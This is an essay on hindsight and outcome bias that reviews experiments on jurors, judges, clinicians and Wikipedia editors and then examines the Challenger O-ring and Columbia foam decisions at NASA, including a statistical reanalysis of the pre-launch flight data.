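Hedden's argument applies most directly to the question of what the evidence supported. Investigators also want to know what the people involved believed, and whether anyone deserves blame for not believing something else. For example, the cancer data might strongly support a link that an analyst failed to find, but whether she deserves blame depends on how hard the statistics were and whether finding the link was her job.

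Hedden extends his argument to beliefs in a footnote. People's confidence usually follows their evidence at least roughly, so an accident that suggests they had stronger evidence of danger also suggests that they were more worried. This is a reasonable inference when there is no record of what they thought, but a reliable record should replace it. NASA's managers put their reasons for flying on a slide in October 2002, and the loss of Columbia doesn't change how much concern they recorded there.

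The same assumption, that people's confidence follows their evidence, also gives a reviewer a reason to think the evidence was weak, because competent engineers looked at the sign and carried on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers stop work nine times in ten when the evidence supports a 30 percent chance of failure, and never stop when it supports 5 percent. If the reviewer starts with 50 percent credence that the evidence supported the higher figure, learning that the engineers carried on lowers it to 9 percent. Learning of the accident then raises it to only about 38 percent. If the engineers would have ignored such alarming evidence half the time, she ends at 75 percent.

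How much an accident reveals about the earlier signs therefore depends on how the organization normally responds to bad news. Someone who already believes, like Kroll and colleagues, that companies often ignore known hazards will reasonably conclude that the signs were clear, while someone who believes that engineers usually act on clear danger will reasonably conclude that they were not. Both can apply Hedden's reasoning correctly, so the accident alone will not settle their dispute.

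In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Aaron Bronfman makes a separate argument much like Hedden's and finds a related exception. In his example, passengers on a sinking ship will crowd onto a liferaft if the evidence suggests that it will reach the shore, and the crowding makes it slightly less likely to get there. Similarly, evidence of danger can lead people to prevent the accident it pointed to.

Bronfman also thinks that criticizing a prediction because it failed can be correct but still unfair, because the critic never had to make the prediction without knowing the answer. He suggests that critics admit they might well have reasoned the same way, and add that the outcome helps everyone see a better way to reason. This approach would suit many accident reports, which have to explain what went wrong without implying that their authors would have caught it.

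Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. A harmful outcome led people to rate the earlier probability of harm as higher, and consequently to assign more blame. Even if part of that increase in probability is justified, it shows only that the earlier evidence supported a higher probability of harm. Blaming someone also requires an argument about what that person could have worked out from the evidence.

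The study of older and younger adults also found that participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable after learning it than they had beforehand, by 12.6 points on average, even though their memories of their own forecasts shifted toward it. An interviewer who only asks witnesses whether they saw an accident coming could confuse how foreseeable it seems to them now with what they remember predicting.

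### Learning about a sign from one accident

An engineer who reads about Columbia learns that foam can break through the front of a shuttle's wing, and this should affect every later decision about foam. She may also conclude, within the limits of Hedden's argument, that the old flight records deserved more concern than she would have given them. But it is hindsight bias to believe that those records already showed what only the accident and its investigation revealed.

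The accident also has to be relevant to the particular sign. For trials, *Hindsight Evidence* proposes asking whether the facts in one side's account were more likely to produce the outcome than the facts in the other's. Someone reviewing an accident can ask whether it was more likely to happen if the alarming reading of the sign was correct than if the mild reading was. If an engine explosion had destroyed Columbia, the accident would not have been evidence about how to read the foam losses.

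If an accident makes the alarming reading of a sign more credible, a safe flight with the same sign must make it less credible, though by a smaller amount because a safe landing was likely under both readings. The table continues the invented example, assuming that all flights with the sign are equally dangerous and that the open question is which reading is correct.

| What the reviewer has counted | Credence in the alarming reading | Estimated chance of failure |
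|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | 50% | 17.5% |
| One failure | 86% | 26.4% |
| One safe flight | 42% | 15.6% |
| Six safe flights | 14% | 8.4% |
| Six safe flights, then one failure | 49% | 17.2% |

A reviewer who counts only the failure puts the probability that the sign meant danger at 86 percent. If she also counts six safe flights, the probability is 49 percent, almost exactly where she began. The failure should still worry her, because it doubles her estimate of the chance that a flight will fail, from 8.4 to 17.2 percent, but she has much less reason to say that the sign had been alarming all along.

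The Columbia timeline also includes six earlier flights that lost foam from the ramp and landed safely, but the percentages do not apply to the real shuttle because those flights were not identical trials. The pieces of foam differed in size and hit different places, if they hit the orbiter at all. Investigators also learn how a failure happened. Once engineers know how foam can open a hole in a wing, a string of safe landings is much less reassuring, because the earlier pieces may have missed.

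The usual way of studying accidents makes this imbalance worse. In the invented example, the reviewer expects a failure 17.5 percent of the time, which would raise her estimate to 26.4 percent. The other 82.5 percent of the time, a safe flight would lower it to 15.6 percent. The increases and decreases cancel out when weighted by how often they happen. But if she opens the file only after a failure, she makes only the increases. She could then come to believe that ordinary signs are far more dangerous than they are, even if she handles each accident correctly.

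Bronfman's best illustration of learning from outcomes avoids this problem. He imagines two self-proclaimed experts who predict a long list of events, and an observer who gradually works out which of them reasons well. The observer can do this because he checks every prediction, including those about events that never happened. Likewise, an investigator who wants to learn from a blowout whether an odd pressure reading is a warning sign would need the records of other wells that gave the same reading, including those that crews finished without trouble.

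## Studies of jurors, clinicians and encyclopedia writers

The students in Fischhoff's experiments only had to estimate probabilities. Juries and accident boards must also decide whether somebody should have acted on what they knew. Several researchers have designed experiments to study that kind of judgment.

### Liability for a flood and a railroad accident

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour slide show with recorded voices about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city had an operator on the bridge in the boating season and had to decide whether to also pay for one in winter, when the river usually freezes. If ice or a loose boat jammed under the bridge, the river could back up and flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge.

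One group watched a planning hearing that took place before the city decided. The others watched a trial in which the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The city had hired nobody, and a barge and some ice had lodged under the bridge in its first winter. Witnesses gave nearly the same testimony in both versions, including evidence both for and against a serious risk of flooding. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never the height of the bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector remembered four or five cases in 40 years, but could not say when they had happened.

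All the students got the same rule, that the city should pay for an operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent, because an operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The judge told the students at the trial to use the probability as it stood when the city made its choice. At the hearing, 6 of 25 students would have hired the operator, while 29 of 51 at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one.

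The students' probability estimates differed much less between the hearing and the trial than their verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski report separate averages for students who ruled each way, which combine to about 9 percent at the hearing and 13 percent at the trial. The legal threshold lay between those figures, so a four-point difference could accompany more than twice as many findings against the city. Students may also have picked a verdict first and then a number to match, since those who ruled the same way gave similar estimates whether or not they knew about the flood.

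A four-point increase is well below Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points. It is also smaller than the increase from doubling the odds, which would have raised the estimate to about 17 percent. This suggests that hindsight adds few points to the estimate for an unlikely event, although one experiment with a prominent 10 percent threshold is weak evidence for that.

The judge also warned half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. The warning made little difference, with 56 percent of those who heard it holding the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the few techniques that have worked made people write down reasons for other outcomes, whereas their students only had to imagine those outcomes.

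Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, made a similar comparison with 277 members of the public and 95 state court judges. In the case they presented, a federal agency had ordered a railroad to stop running freight trains on a stretch of track until it made improvements there. Some participants decided whether to lift the order. Others learned that the trains had kept running, legally, because the order had not yet taken effect, and that an accident had then damaged a river and the homes and businesses along it. This second group decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.

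| Who judged | Case | Against the defendant, before the event | Against the defendant, after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Flood | 24% | 57% |
| Mock jurors | Railroad | 33% | 67% |
| Judges | Railroad | 15% | 25% |

The odds of a decision against the defendant roughly quadrupled among students and mock jurors. The increase among judges could be due to chance, although Hastie and Viscusi expect a larger sample would have confirmed it.

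The judges did show hindsight bias about the risk. Like the mock jurors, they put the chance of a serious accident almost twice as high when they knew that one had happened. But they were less willing than the mock jurors to punish the railroad. Punitive damages require recklessness, which is much worse than ordinary negligence, and the judges seem to have applied that standard more strictly. None of the judges in the half with the lower risk estimates ruled against the railroad after the accident, even though by some of those estimates the repairs would have been worth the money.

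Participants in the two versions therefore answered different legal questions, so the change in verdicts reflects both hindsight and the different question. The probability estimates are easier to compare. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert disputes the contrast between jurors and judges, arguing that the data as a whole show about the same bias in both. Exxon also helped pay for the research, and Hastie and Viscusi list the Exxon Valdez oil spill among the kinds of cases in which they think juries overreact. This is a reason to be cautious about their advice on juries, but Kamin and Rachlinski had already found a similar effect on verdicts.

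Hindsight bias may also affect judges' verdicts. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which judges considered a criminal case. Those who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often.

Hindsight bias is much harder to find in a real verdict, because no court tries the same case without the accident. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) opens with six Italian scientists and a former official who met in L'Aquila in 2009 and concluded that nobody could predict a major earthquake. Six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people, and in 2012 a court sentenced all seven to prison for manslaughter. Bernstein and colleagues attribute the verdict to hindsight. They may be right, and an appeals court cleared the six scientists in 2014,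 but the conviction alone doesn't show how the judge would have viewed the same meeting if no earthquake had followed.

### Identical care and different injuries

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether experts show outcome bias. They took 21 real cases in which a patient was injured under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

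These effects are large for reviewers judging their own specialty. They concern only blame, because nobody asked the reviewers how foreseeable the injury had been. All the reviewers knew that the patient had come to some harm, so the experiment cannot show how they would have rated the same care if the patient had come to none.

Hedden's argument is a partial defense of the anesthesiologists. A case summary omits details, so a permanent injury might be some evidence that the care was worse than the summary suggests. But how long an injury lasts also depends on the patient and on luck, so this evidence seems too weak to justify a shift of about 30 points.

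The researchers had a practical reason to worry, because Cheney helped lead a project that used malpractice claims to find the causes of anesthesia accidents. APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* explains that the project depended on independent reviewers to assess the role of substandard care. If reviewers rate the same care lower when the injury is permanent, they will overstate how often substandard care leads to the worst injuries.

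The severity of the harm does not always affect people's judgments. *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) reports that some mock jurors in the railroad experiment read that the accident had done $240,000 of damage and others $24 million, and that the difference had no effect on any of their judgments. In a survey of physicians about malpractice cases in primary care, changing the patient's outcome had little effect on whether they thought the patient should have seen a specialist, but changing how the patient had first appeared to the doctor had a large effect. Perhaps the outcome influences physicians less when they answer a specific question about what to do next than when they give a colleague's work a general grade.

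### Tumors on old X-rays

The reviewers in all these experiments worked from verbal descriptions. Radiologists, however, can re-examine the image a colleague read and check whether the sign was there. Muhm and colleagues did this in a lung-screening program at the Mayo Clinic and found that many of the tumors the first readers had missed were visible on the earlier radiographs.

Heelan and colleagues reviewed radiographs of 168 lung cancer patients whose first examination had been negative. Later routine screening found 102 of the tumors, and in 65 percent of those cases the earlier films showed evidence of cancer. In a Dutch study summarized in Relias Media's *The Miss Rate of Lung Cancer in Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, doctors missed about 19 percent of lung cancers on films where the tumor was visible in retrospect, mostly because other structures in the chest overlapped it. The two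 percentages are not directly comparable, because Heelan and colleagues counted only cancers that were not found at an earlier examination.

These tumors differ from the ambiguous facts in the Gurkha passage because they really were on the film. But the second reader knows that the patient has cancer and roughly where to look, while the first reader had to search the whole chest of someone who was probably healthy. The second reader's success is therefore poor evidence that a competent radiologist would have found the tumor the first time. The two foam losses that nobody noticed until after the Columbia accident are similar, since pictures of them existed all along.

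The first readers may still have been at fault. Some of these tumors may have been easy to see, but someone who re-examines the films knowing the diagnosis can't tell which. A fairer test would mix the old films with films from healthy people and give them to radiologists who don't know which are which. It would also show how often a similar shadow turns out to be harmless. Roese and Vohs begin their review with a malpractice case in which the testifying physician did know the diagnosis. This physician had a later X-ray with an unmistakable tumor on it, and testified that the first physician should have seen the tumor on the earlier one.

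Finding a sign earlier would not always have changed much either. In 57 percent of the cases missed in the Dutch study, the delay had no effect on the stage of the cancer. In the study by Heelan and colleagues, patients whose earlier films showed evidence of cancer tended to survive longer than the others, presumably because a slow-growing tumor is visible for years before anyone diagnoses it.

### Encyclopedia articles before and after disasters

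Most people learn about a disaster from written accounts rather than the original files. Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, so researchers can study how such accounts change. In *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2018) compared versions of articles from before and after many kinds of events. Most articles showed no hindsight bias, but those about disasters clearly did.

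The researchers then gave biased articles to readers. Those who had never heard of the event showed hindsight bias afterwards, and those who knew about it and already showed the bias showed more. The researchers measured how foreseeable or inevitable the event seemed, and readers did not have to blame anybody. In *Cultural Interpretations of Global Information*, 446 people in six countries read one of two versions of an article about the Fukushima nuclear plant. The version from after the disaster increased the bias regardless of the readers' cultural style of thinking.

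Meuer and colleagues (2022) studied the reasons for hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, using 40 articles and experiments in which 720 people worked on articles. Writers produced more biased text when an event seemed to demand an explanation and when they had information about its causes. Accident reports meet both conditions to an unusual degree. The researchers found no sign that content rules, such as Wikipedia's requirement for reliable sources, made a difference. Careful sourcing will not help much if every statement is true and the bias comes from which statements the writer includes.

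The Wikipedia studies come closer than Fischhoff's experiments to measuring this kind of selection, but part of what they count as bias is good editing. If a plant floods and its article did not mention the sea wall, editors should add a section on it. Readers are mistaken if they assume the sea wall was as prominent in what people read and wrote about the plant before the flood. They can check by opening the version of the article from the day before.

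In *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) found less hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles than in individuals' own judgments.

### Lucky escapes

The outcomes discussed so far were bad, but most risky decisions turn out well. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organizations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes.

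In the first experiment, students and people who worked for NASA rated a fictional project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. This is outcome bias again, but here it protected a manager who had escaped failure by luck.

In later experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone received the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the statistical risk, which was the same for both groups, from how dangerous the situation felt.

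A safe outcome can be evidence of safety, as the invented shuttle flights in the previous section showed. But these participants already had the failure data, and a lucky escape should have added little to it. The experiments therefore support the idea that safe landings could have made foam losses look harmless to NASA's engineers. People who judge by outcomes in this way can also miss a warning sign before an accident and find it obvious afterwards, so an inquiry may condemn a decision that everyone praised while it worked.

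A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. A report could describe the 1988 landing of Atlantis either way, by calling it a safe return or by stressing that the lost tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate.

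## What NASA's engineers saw before Challenger and Columbia

NASA's engineers wrote their own descriptions after every shuttle flight, whereas participants in the near-miss experiments read descriptions written by researchers. Diane Vaughan used the engineers' paperwork to study why NASA launched Challenger on January 28, 1986.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct behind the Challenger disaster. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report gave her the impression of "amoral, calculating managers" who knew about a flaw and kept flying. She changed her mind when she read the documents behind that report in the National Archives. In one exchange, a member of the investigating commission misunderstood how NASA had made its decision because he didn't know the technical language used by the manager he was questioning.

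Vaughan takes the decisions in chronological order and explains each one by what the people making it knew at the time. For a 1984 launch, that means the tests and inspections up to 1984, in the terms engineers then used. This keeps later facts out of the explanation, but she still chose to follow the paperwork on the booster seals because she knew a seal failure had destroyed Challenger. Many other parts of the shuttle had problems on every mission, and engineers in 1984 did not know which of these would matter.

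### Damage to the booster seals

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Crews connected the segments at "field joints," where two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, kept hot gas from escaping. Another joint, with its own rings, connected the booster to its nozzle. Putty shielded the rings from the heat, and neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch them.

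The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes a 1977 pressure test in which the metal around the rings bent apart instead of together, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected quickly, writing in a January 1978 memo that proper sealing was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure." Thiokol doubted that the bending would cause much trouble. In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint as one whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup and kept flying.

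The Commission's flight-by-flight table shows what inspectors found on the boosters after they fell into the sea. These are the five most important cases.

| Launch | Joint temperature | Damage | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Gas eroded primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted it as below a calculated limit |
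| January 1985 | 53°F | Gas passed primary rings in two field joints and heated a secondary ring | NASA accepted it, though Thiokol named cold as a factor |
| April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and its backup eroded | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Gas passed primary rings in two field joints | Nobody raised it at the next flight's top-level review |

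Vaughan calls some of these signals *mixed*, meaning that a flight with little or no damage followed one with more. The erosion of November 1981 was the deepest found on a primary ring in a field joint before the accident. Yet by the end of 1983, inspectors had examined the boosters from six more flights and found no damage in the field joints, only signs of heat in the nozzle joints of one flight. Thiokol had meanwhile attributed the erosion to holes in the putty and switched to a different putty. The undamaged seals made it easy to believe that the engineers had the problem under control, although four of the six flights used the old putty.

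A signal was *weak* if it fell outside earlier experience but seemed unlikely to recur. Before the launch of January 1985, the shuttle stood on the pad through three nights of unprecedented cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the boosters afterwards, testified that the grease between the rings was "blackened just like coal." Thiokol told Marshall that the low temperature had made leakage more likely, but also that the flight had experienced the worst temperature change in Florida's history. If that was right, a repeat was unlikely, but Florida was even colder a year later.

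Damage became routine when it happened often enough. From February 1984 until Challenger's last launch, 12 of 15 flights returned with signs of heat or gas on a booster seal, so finding none would have been more surprising.

These categories fit the record well, but they may be too flexible. Vaughan counts rare damage as a weak signal, frequent damage as routine and anything in between as mixed, so it is hard to think of a sequence she could not explain. Her best answer is that NASA did stop flights for other problems. It halted them over a cracked fuel duct and, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, sometimes for months over faults such as bad wiring, because engineers saw a clear connection between those faults and losing the shuttle. Managers who were willing to ground the fleet for a duct were probably not knowingly gambling with the seals. But NASA's own list of critical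 parts made the same connection for a leaking booster joint, giving its effect as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew". The strength of a signal therefore depended partly on how NASA had already decided to treat it.

### How damage became acceptable

The O-ring files show how the normalization of deviance worked. After the damage of February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure in a laboratory test. Marshall's problem-tracking system therefore recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches." Engineers now accepted erosion up to a set depth in a joint designed to have none. When the next rings came back with erosion below that limit, engineers could count them as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted.

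The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares this growing body of accepted experience to an "elastic waistband." NASA treated each flight that survived with damage as evidence for flying the next one.

On the April 1985 flight, gas burned 0.171 inches into the primary ring of a nozzle joint, which exceeded the limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, pointed out that the calculation assumed the ring had sealed, and this ring never had. He blamed the leak test that crews ran before launch. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hold the pressure by itself, so the test could miss a bad ring. Marshall raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints to 200 pounds, as it already had for the field joints.

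That was a reasonable diagnosis, but higher test pressure was known to blow more holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 percent at a test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch to 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200.

At a hearing after the accident, the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should have been suspect for the field joints too. Boisjoly had made a similar criticism in July 1985, before the accident made it easy to make. He wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the same failure could occur in a field joint, that whether the joint held would then be "a jump ball," and that the result could be "loss of human life."

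People usually speak of normalized deviance only after something has gone wrong. If the seals had never failed, we might read the same files as a record of engineers learning that their design had more margin than they thought. One way to tell the two apart without knowing the outcome is to check whether the analysis made predictions that came true. By that test, the case for flying became much weaker in mid-1985. A newer analysis had by then lowered the predicted maximum erosion to 0.070 inches. The actual figure was more than twice as high, and the Presidential Commission found that this was not mentioned at the top-level review in July.

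The physicist Richard Feynman, also on the Commission, said that NASA had been playing "a kind of Russian roulette," lowering its standards each time it got away with a launch. The Columbia board replied that the comparison works only in hindsight, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that he might die. The board is right that most managers did not see the launches that way. But Feynman's criticism of their reasoning did not require hindsight, since anyone could have said in 1985, before the explosion, that surviving a risk several times does not show that it is small.

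The evidence in the files is also mixed on whether hindsight was already making the damage look harmless between flights. Safe landings reassured managers, which is consistent with the near-miss experiments, but they did not reassure Boisjoly. He was most alarmed by the flights of January and April 1985, both of which landed safely.

### How the warnings shrank on the way up

Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review with four levels, starting with the contractor and ending at headquarters. Each level relied on the one below for its engineering analysis and passed on a shorter version. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for how this process can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run independent tests. An outside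 safety panel had more independence but visited infrequently.

In the review after the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Mulloy took Marshall's shuttle office an 18-page briefing that listed low temperature as a concern. By the time the briefing reached headquarters, it was a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

Other parts of the record fit Vaughan's theory less well. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle program's managers in Houston about any launch constraint. Mulloy imposed one in July 1985 and waived it for six flights in a row, but the managers in Houston apparently never heard about it. That broke the rules, whereas Vaughan found that the agency consistently followed its procedures. On January 23, 1986, staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed because Thiokol had proposed closing it. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer,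 told the Commission he had requested the closure "because I was asked to do it," although the company was still looking for a solution.

In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol also briefed officials at NASA headquarters on every known case of erosion and called the poor backup seal in the field joints "most critical." They still concluded that it was safe to fly. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Structural secrecy explains little here, because the officials had the information and accepted the conclusion that flying was safe.

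Not everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem before the Challenger accident, although Vaughan states that everyone did. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, wrote afterward of a "secret seal, which no one that we know knew about."

### The same analysis applied to foam

The Columbia board tried to view each loss of foam as NASA's engineers and managers had viewed it, and found the same pattern of mixed, weak and routine signals. Vaughan was on the board's staff, so its finding does not independently confirm hers.

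Like burned seals, falling foam violated the design, which did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle. The shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that light pressure from a thumbnail left a mark. NASA had to replace more than 300 of them after debris damaged Columbia on the first flight in 1981. But NASA had always expected to replace some tiles and had budgeted for it, so repairing foam damage became part of routine maintenance.

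Some foam loss was routine. Photographs show it on 65 flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board inferred from dents in the tiles that foam had also come off on the other 48, which would mean that every flight lost foam. Foam came off the left bipod ramp much less often, on about 10 percent of the flights with usable images.

NASA's concern about foam loss from the ramp faded, as its handling of successive cases shows. After foam came off in 1983, NASA closed the case once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork included nothing about correcting the cause. After another loss in January 1990, engineers made small vent holes in the foam to release trapped gas. In June 1992 a piece about 26 inches long came off, and the shuttle landed with the largest area of tile damage in the program's history. One NASA office closed that case as an "accepted flight risk," and another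 closed it because it considered foam loss not to be a safety issue. These findings differ under NASA's own definitions, because the first means that a threat exists and the agency will tolerate it.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters on the shuttle Atlantis. Engineers reasoned that the hit had done no serious harm and that another of its size was unlikely. In the view of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they had treated a strong warning as a weak one.

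After Challenger, NASA started sorting anomalies into "in-family" problems, which it had seen before and believed it understood, and "out-of-family" ones, which were supposed to get more attention. This reform made matters worse, because foam was in-family and therefore got less attention.

The board itself nearly mistook a coincidence for a missed warning. Five of the seven known ramp losses were on Columbia, and at first it seemed that NASA had overlooked a trend in one orbiter. The board then noticed that NASA had images of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30. This difference in coverage explains much of the pattern, though perhaps not all. If the losses had been spread randomly over the photographed flights, Columbia would have had at least five of the seven only about one time in twenty.

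Booster engineers left a record of their growing concern before Challenger, but the board found "no paper trail showing escalating concern" about foam before Columbia. Many engineers did worry about Columbia after they saw the foam strike on film, and they asked for better images of the wing. Managers canceled the first request and asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. The shuttle was in orbit by then, so this dispute could affect only the chance of a rescue or repair.

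### The objection on the eve of the Challenger launch

On the night before Challenger's launch, the forecast for the morning was 31°F. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., 34 people at three sites argued about it for two and a half hours. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that he opposed the launch because of the hardware he had inspected in January 1985.

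Mulloy did not accept the argument. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, voted without their engineers, and came back in favor of launching. When a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke.

The objection to launching Challenger was a clear case of an overruled warning, which the record on Columbia's foam lacks. It was raised before the launch, so hindsight did not create it. Test data also gave engineers reason to worry about cold. A booster seal had to work within a fraction of a second. In bench tests in 1985, Thiokol squeezed an O-ring and then moved the metal away from it, as happened in the joint at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

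The officials who gave final approval did not know about the written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Presidential Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, knew about Thiokol's concerns but testified that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell those officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

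The same article reports NASA's defense that the engineers' data "didn't hold together." This defense had some merit. Gas had leaked past two field-joint rings at 75°F in October 1985, so warm weather did not prevent leaks, and Boisjoly admitted he had no data to quantify the effect of cold. Thiokol had also told headquarters in August that it was safe to keep flying, and had asked in December to close the O-ring problem. Even Boisjoly, in his alarming July memo, had asked for a team to fix the joint, not for a halt to flights. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, did believe the company should stop shipping boosters, but he had raised this only with colleagues and said, in effect, that he had told "not the right people."

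A manager could therefore find the sudden objection hard to reconcile with what Thiokol had said for months. But NASA had justified flying with damaged seals by saying that the damage was within its experience, and a launch at 31°F was 22 degrees outside that experience. By its own reasoning, NASA should have asked for proof that the launch was safe. The Columbia board points out that NASA instead asked the engineers to prove the launch was unsafe.

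### The flights without damage

The data the engineers and managers discussed that night left out most of the flights. Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching note, reprints the introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, a 1989 article by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. It includes a plot of the seven flights with damage in the field joints. The plot shows a lot of damage at 53°F, some at 75°F and less in between, and participants concluded that the flight history gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

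Flights without damage were missing because people thought they showed nothing about temperature, but the most important information was that all of them had launched in warmer weather. Simonoff (1999) lists the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA could inspect. All four launched at 63°F or below had damage in a field joint, compared with three of the 19 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones.

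Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analyzed the 23 flights with logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated at least a 13 percent probability of catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F. Postponing the launch until it was 60°F would have reduced that minimum to 2 percent.

"Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" (1989) used only data from before the launch, but it was written after the cause of the accident was known. Its stated aim was to give more substance to the Rogers Commission's finding that a careful analysis would have revealed the effect of cold. An engineer in 1986 would have had to choose the variable, the joints and the tests without knowing the cause.

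Engineers had reason to consider temperature before the accident. Thiokol had named it as a factor in February 1985, and the forecast made it the subject of the teleconference. Even someone who had tried ten irrelevant variables would have had only about a 4 percent chance of finding so strong a pattern in any of them. The pattern was weaker just after the January 1985 flight, when the three coldest flights were all among the five with damage, which would happen by chance about one time in 36.

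The leak test, rather than the cold, might have caused the damage, because all four cold flights took place after Marshall had raised the test pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds. Comparing only the 15 flights from that period removes most of this problem. The four coldest all had damage, as did two of the other 11. If temperature made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in 90, so there is still evidence that temperature mattered.

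Which joints are counted matters more. If the nozzle joints are included, 14 of the 23 flights had damage, and ten of those 14 launched at 66°F or above. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the four coldest flights would all be among those 14 about one time in nine. But engineers had good reason to treat the field joints separately, since the August briefing had singled out their weak backup seal.

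Thiokol had also fired 11 boosters on the ground without any damage to a field joint, and four of those firings were colder than any earlier launch, at 40, 45, 49 and 52°F. Adding them to the flights gives damage in four of 12 cold cases and three of 22 warm ones, a much weaker pattern. The Commission found that the ground tests were a poor guide to flight, partly because Thiokol fired the boosters lying on their side. Leaving the tests out is therefore defensible, but someone at the teleconference would have had to argue for it.

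The 13 percent estimate is also much less certain than it looks. It requires extending the curve to 22 degrees below the coldest flight. It also requires further assumptions about how likely a damaged ring was to destroy the shuttle, because no field joint had failed catastrophically on any of the 23 flights. This uncertainty did not justify launching, since a manager did not need to know whether the risk was 5 percent or 30 percent to wait for a warmer day.

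NASA did not usually make such estimates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability: "statistics don't count for anything." After the accident, a National Academies committee used the old O-ring data to illustrate how NASA could analyze trends and risks. But nobody needed a regression to notice that the flights without O-ring damage were missing, and leaving them out would have been a mistake even if Challenger had not exploded.

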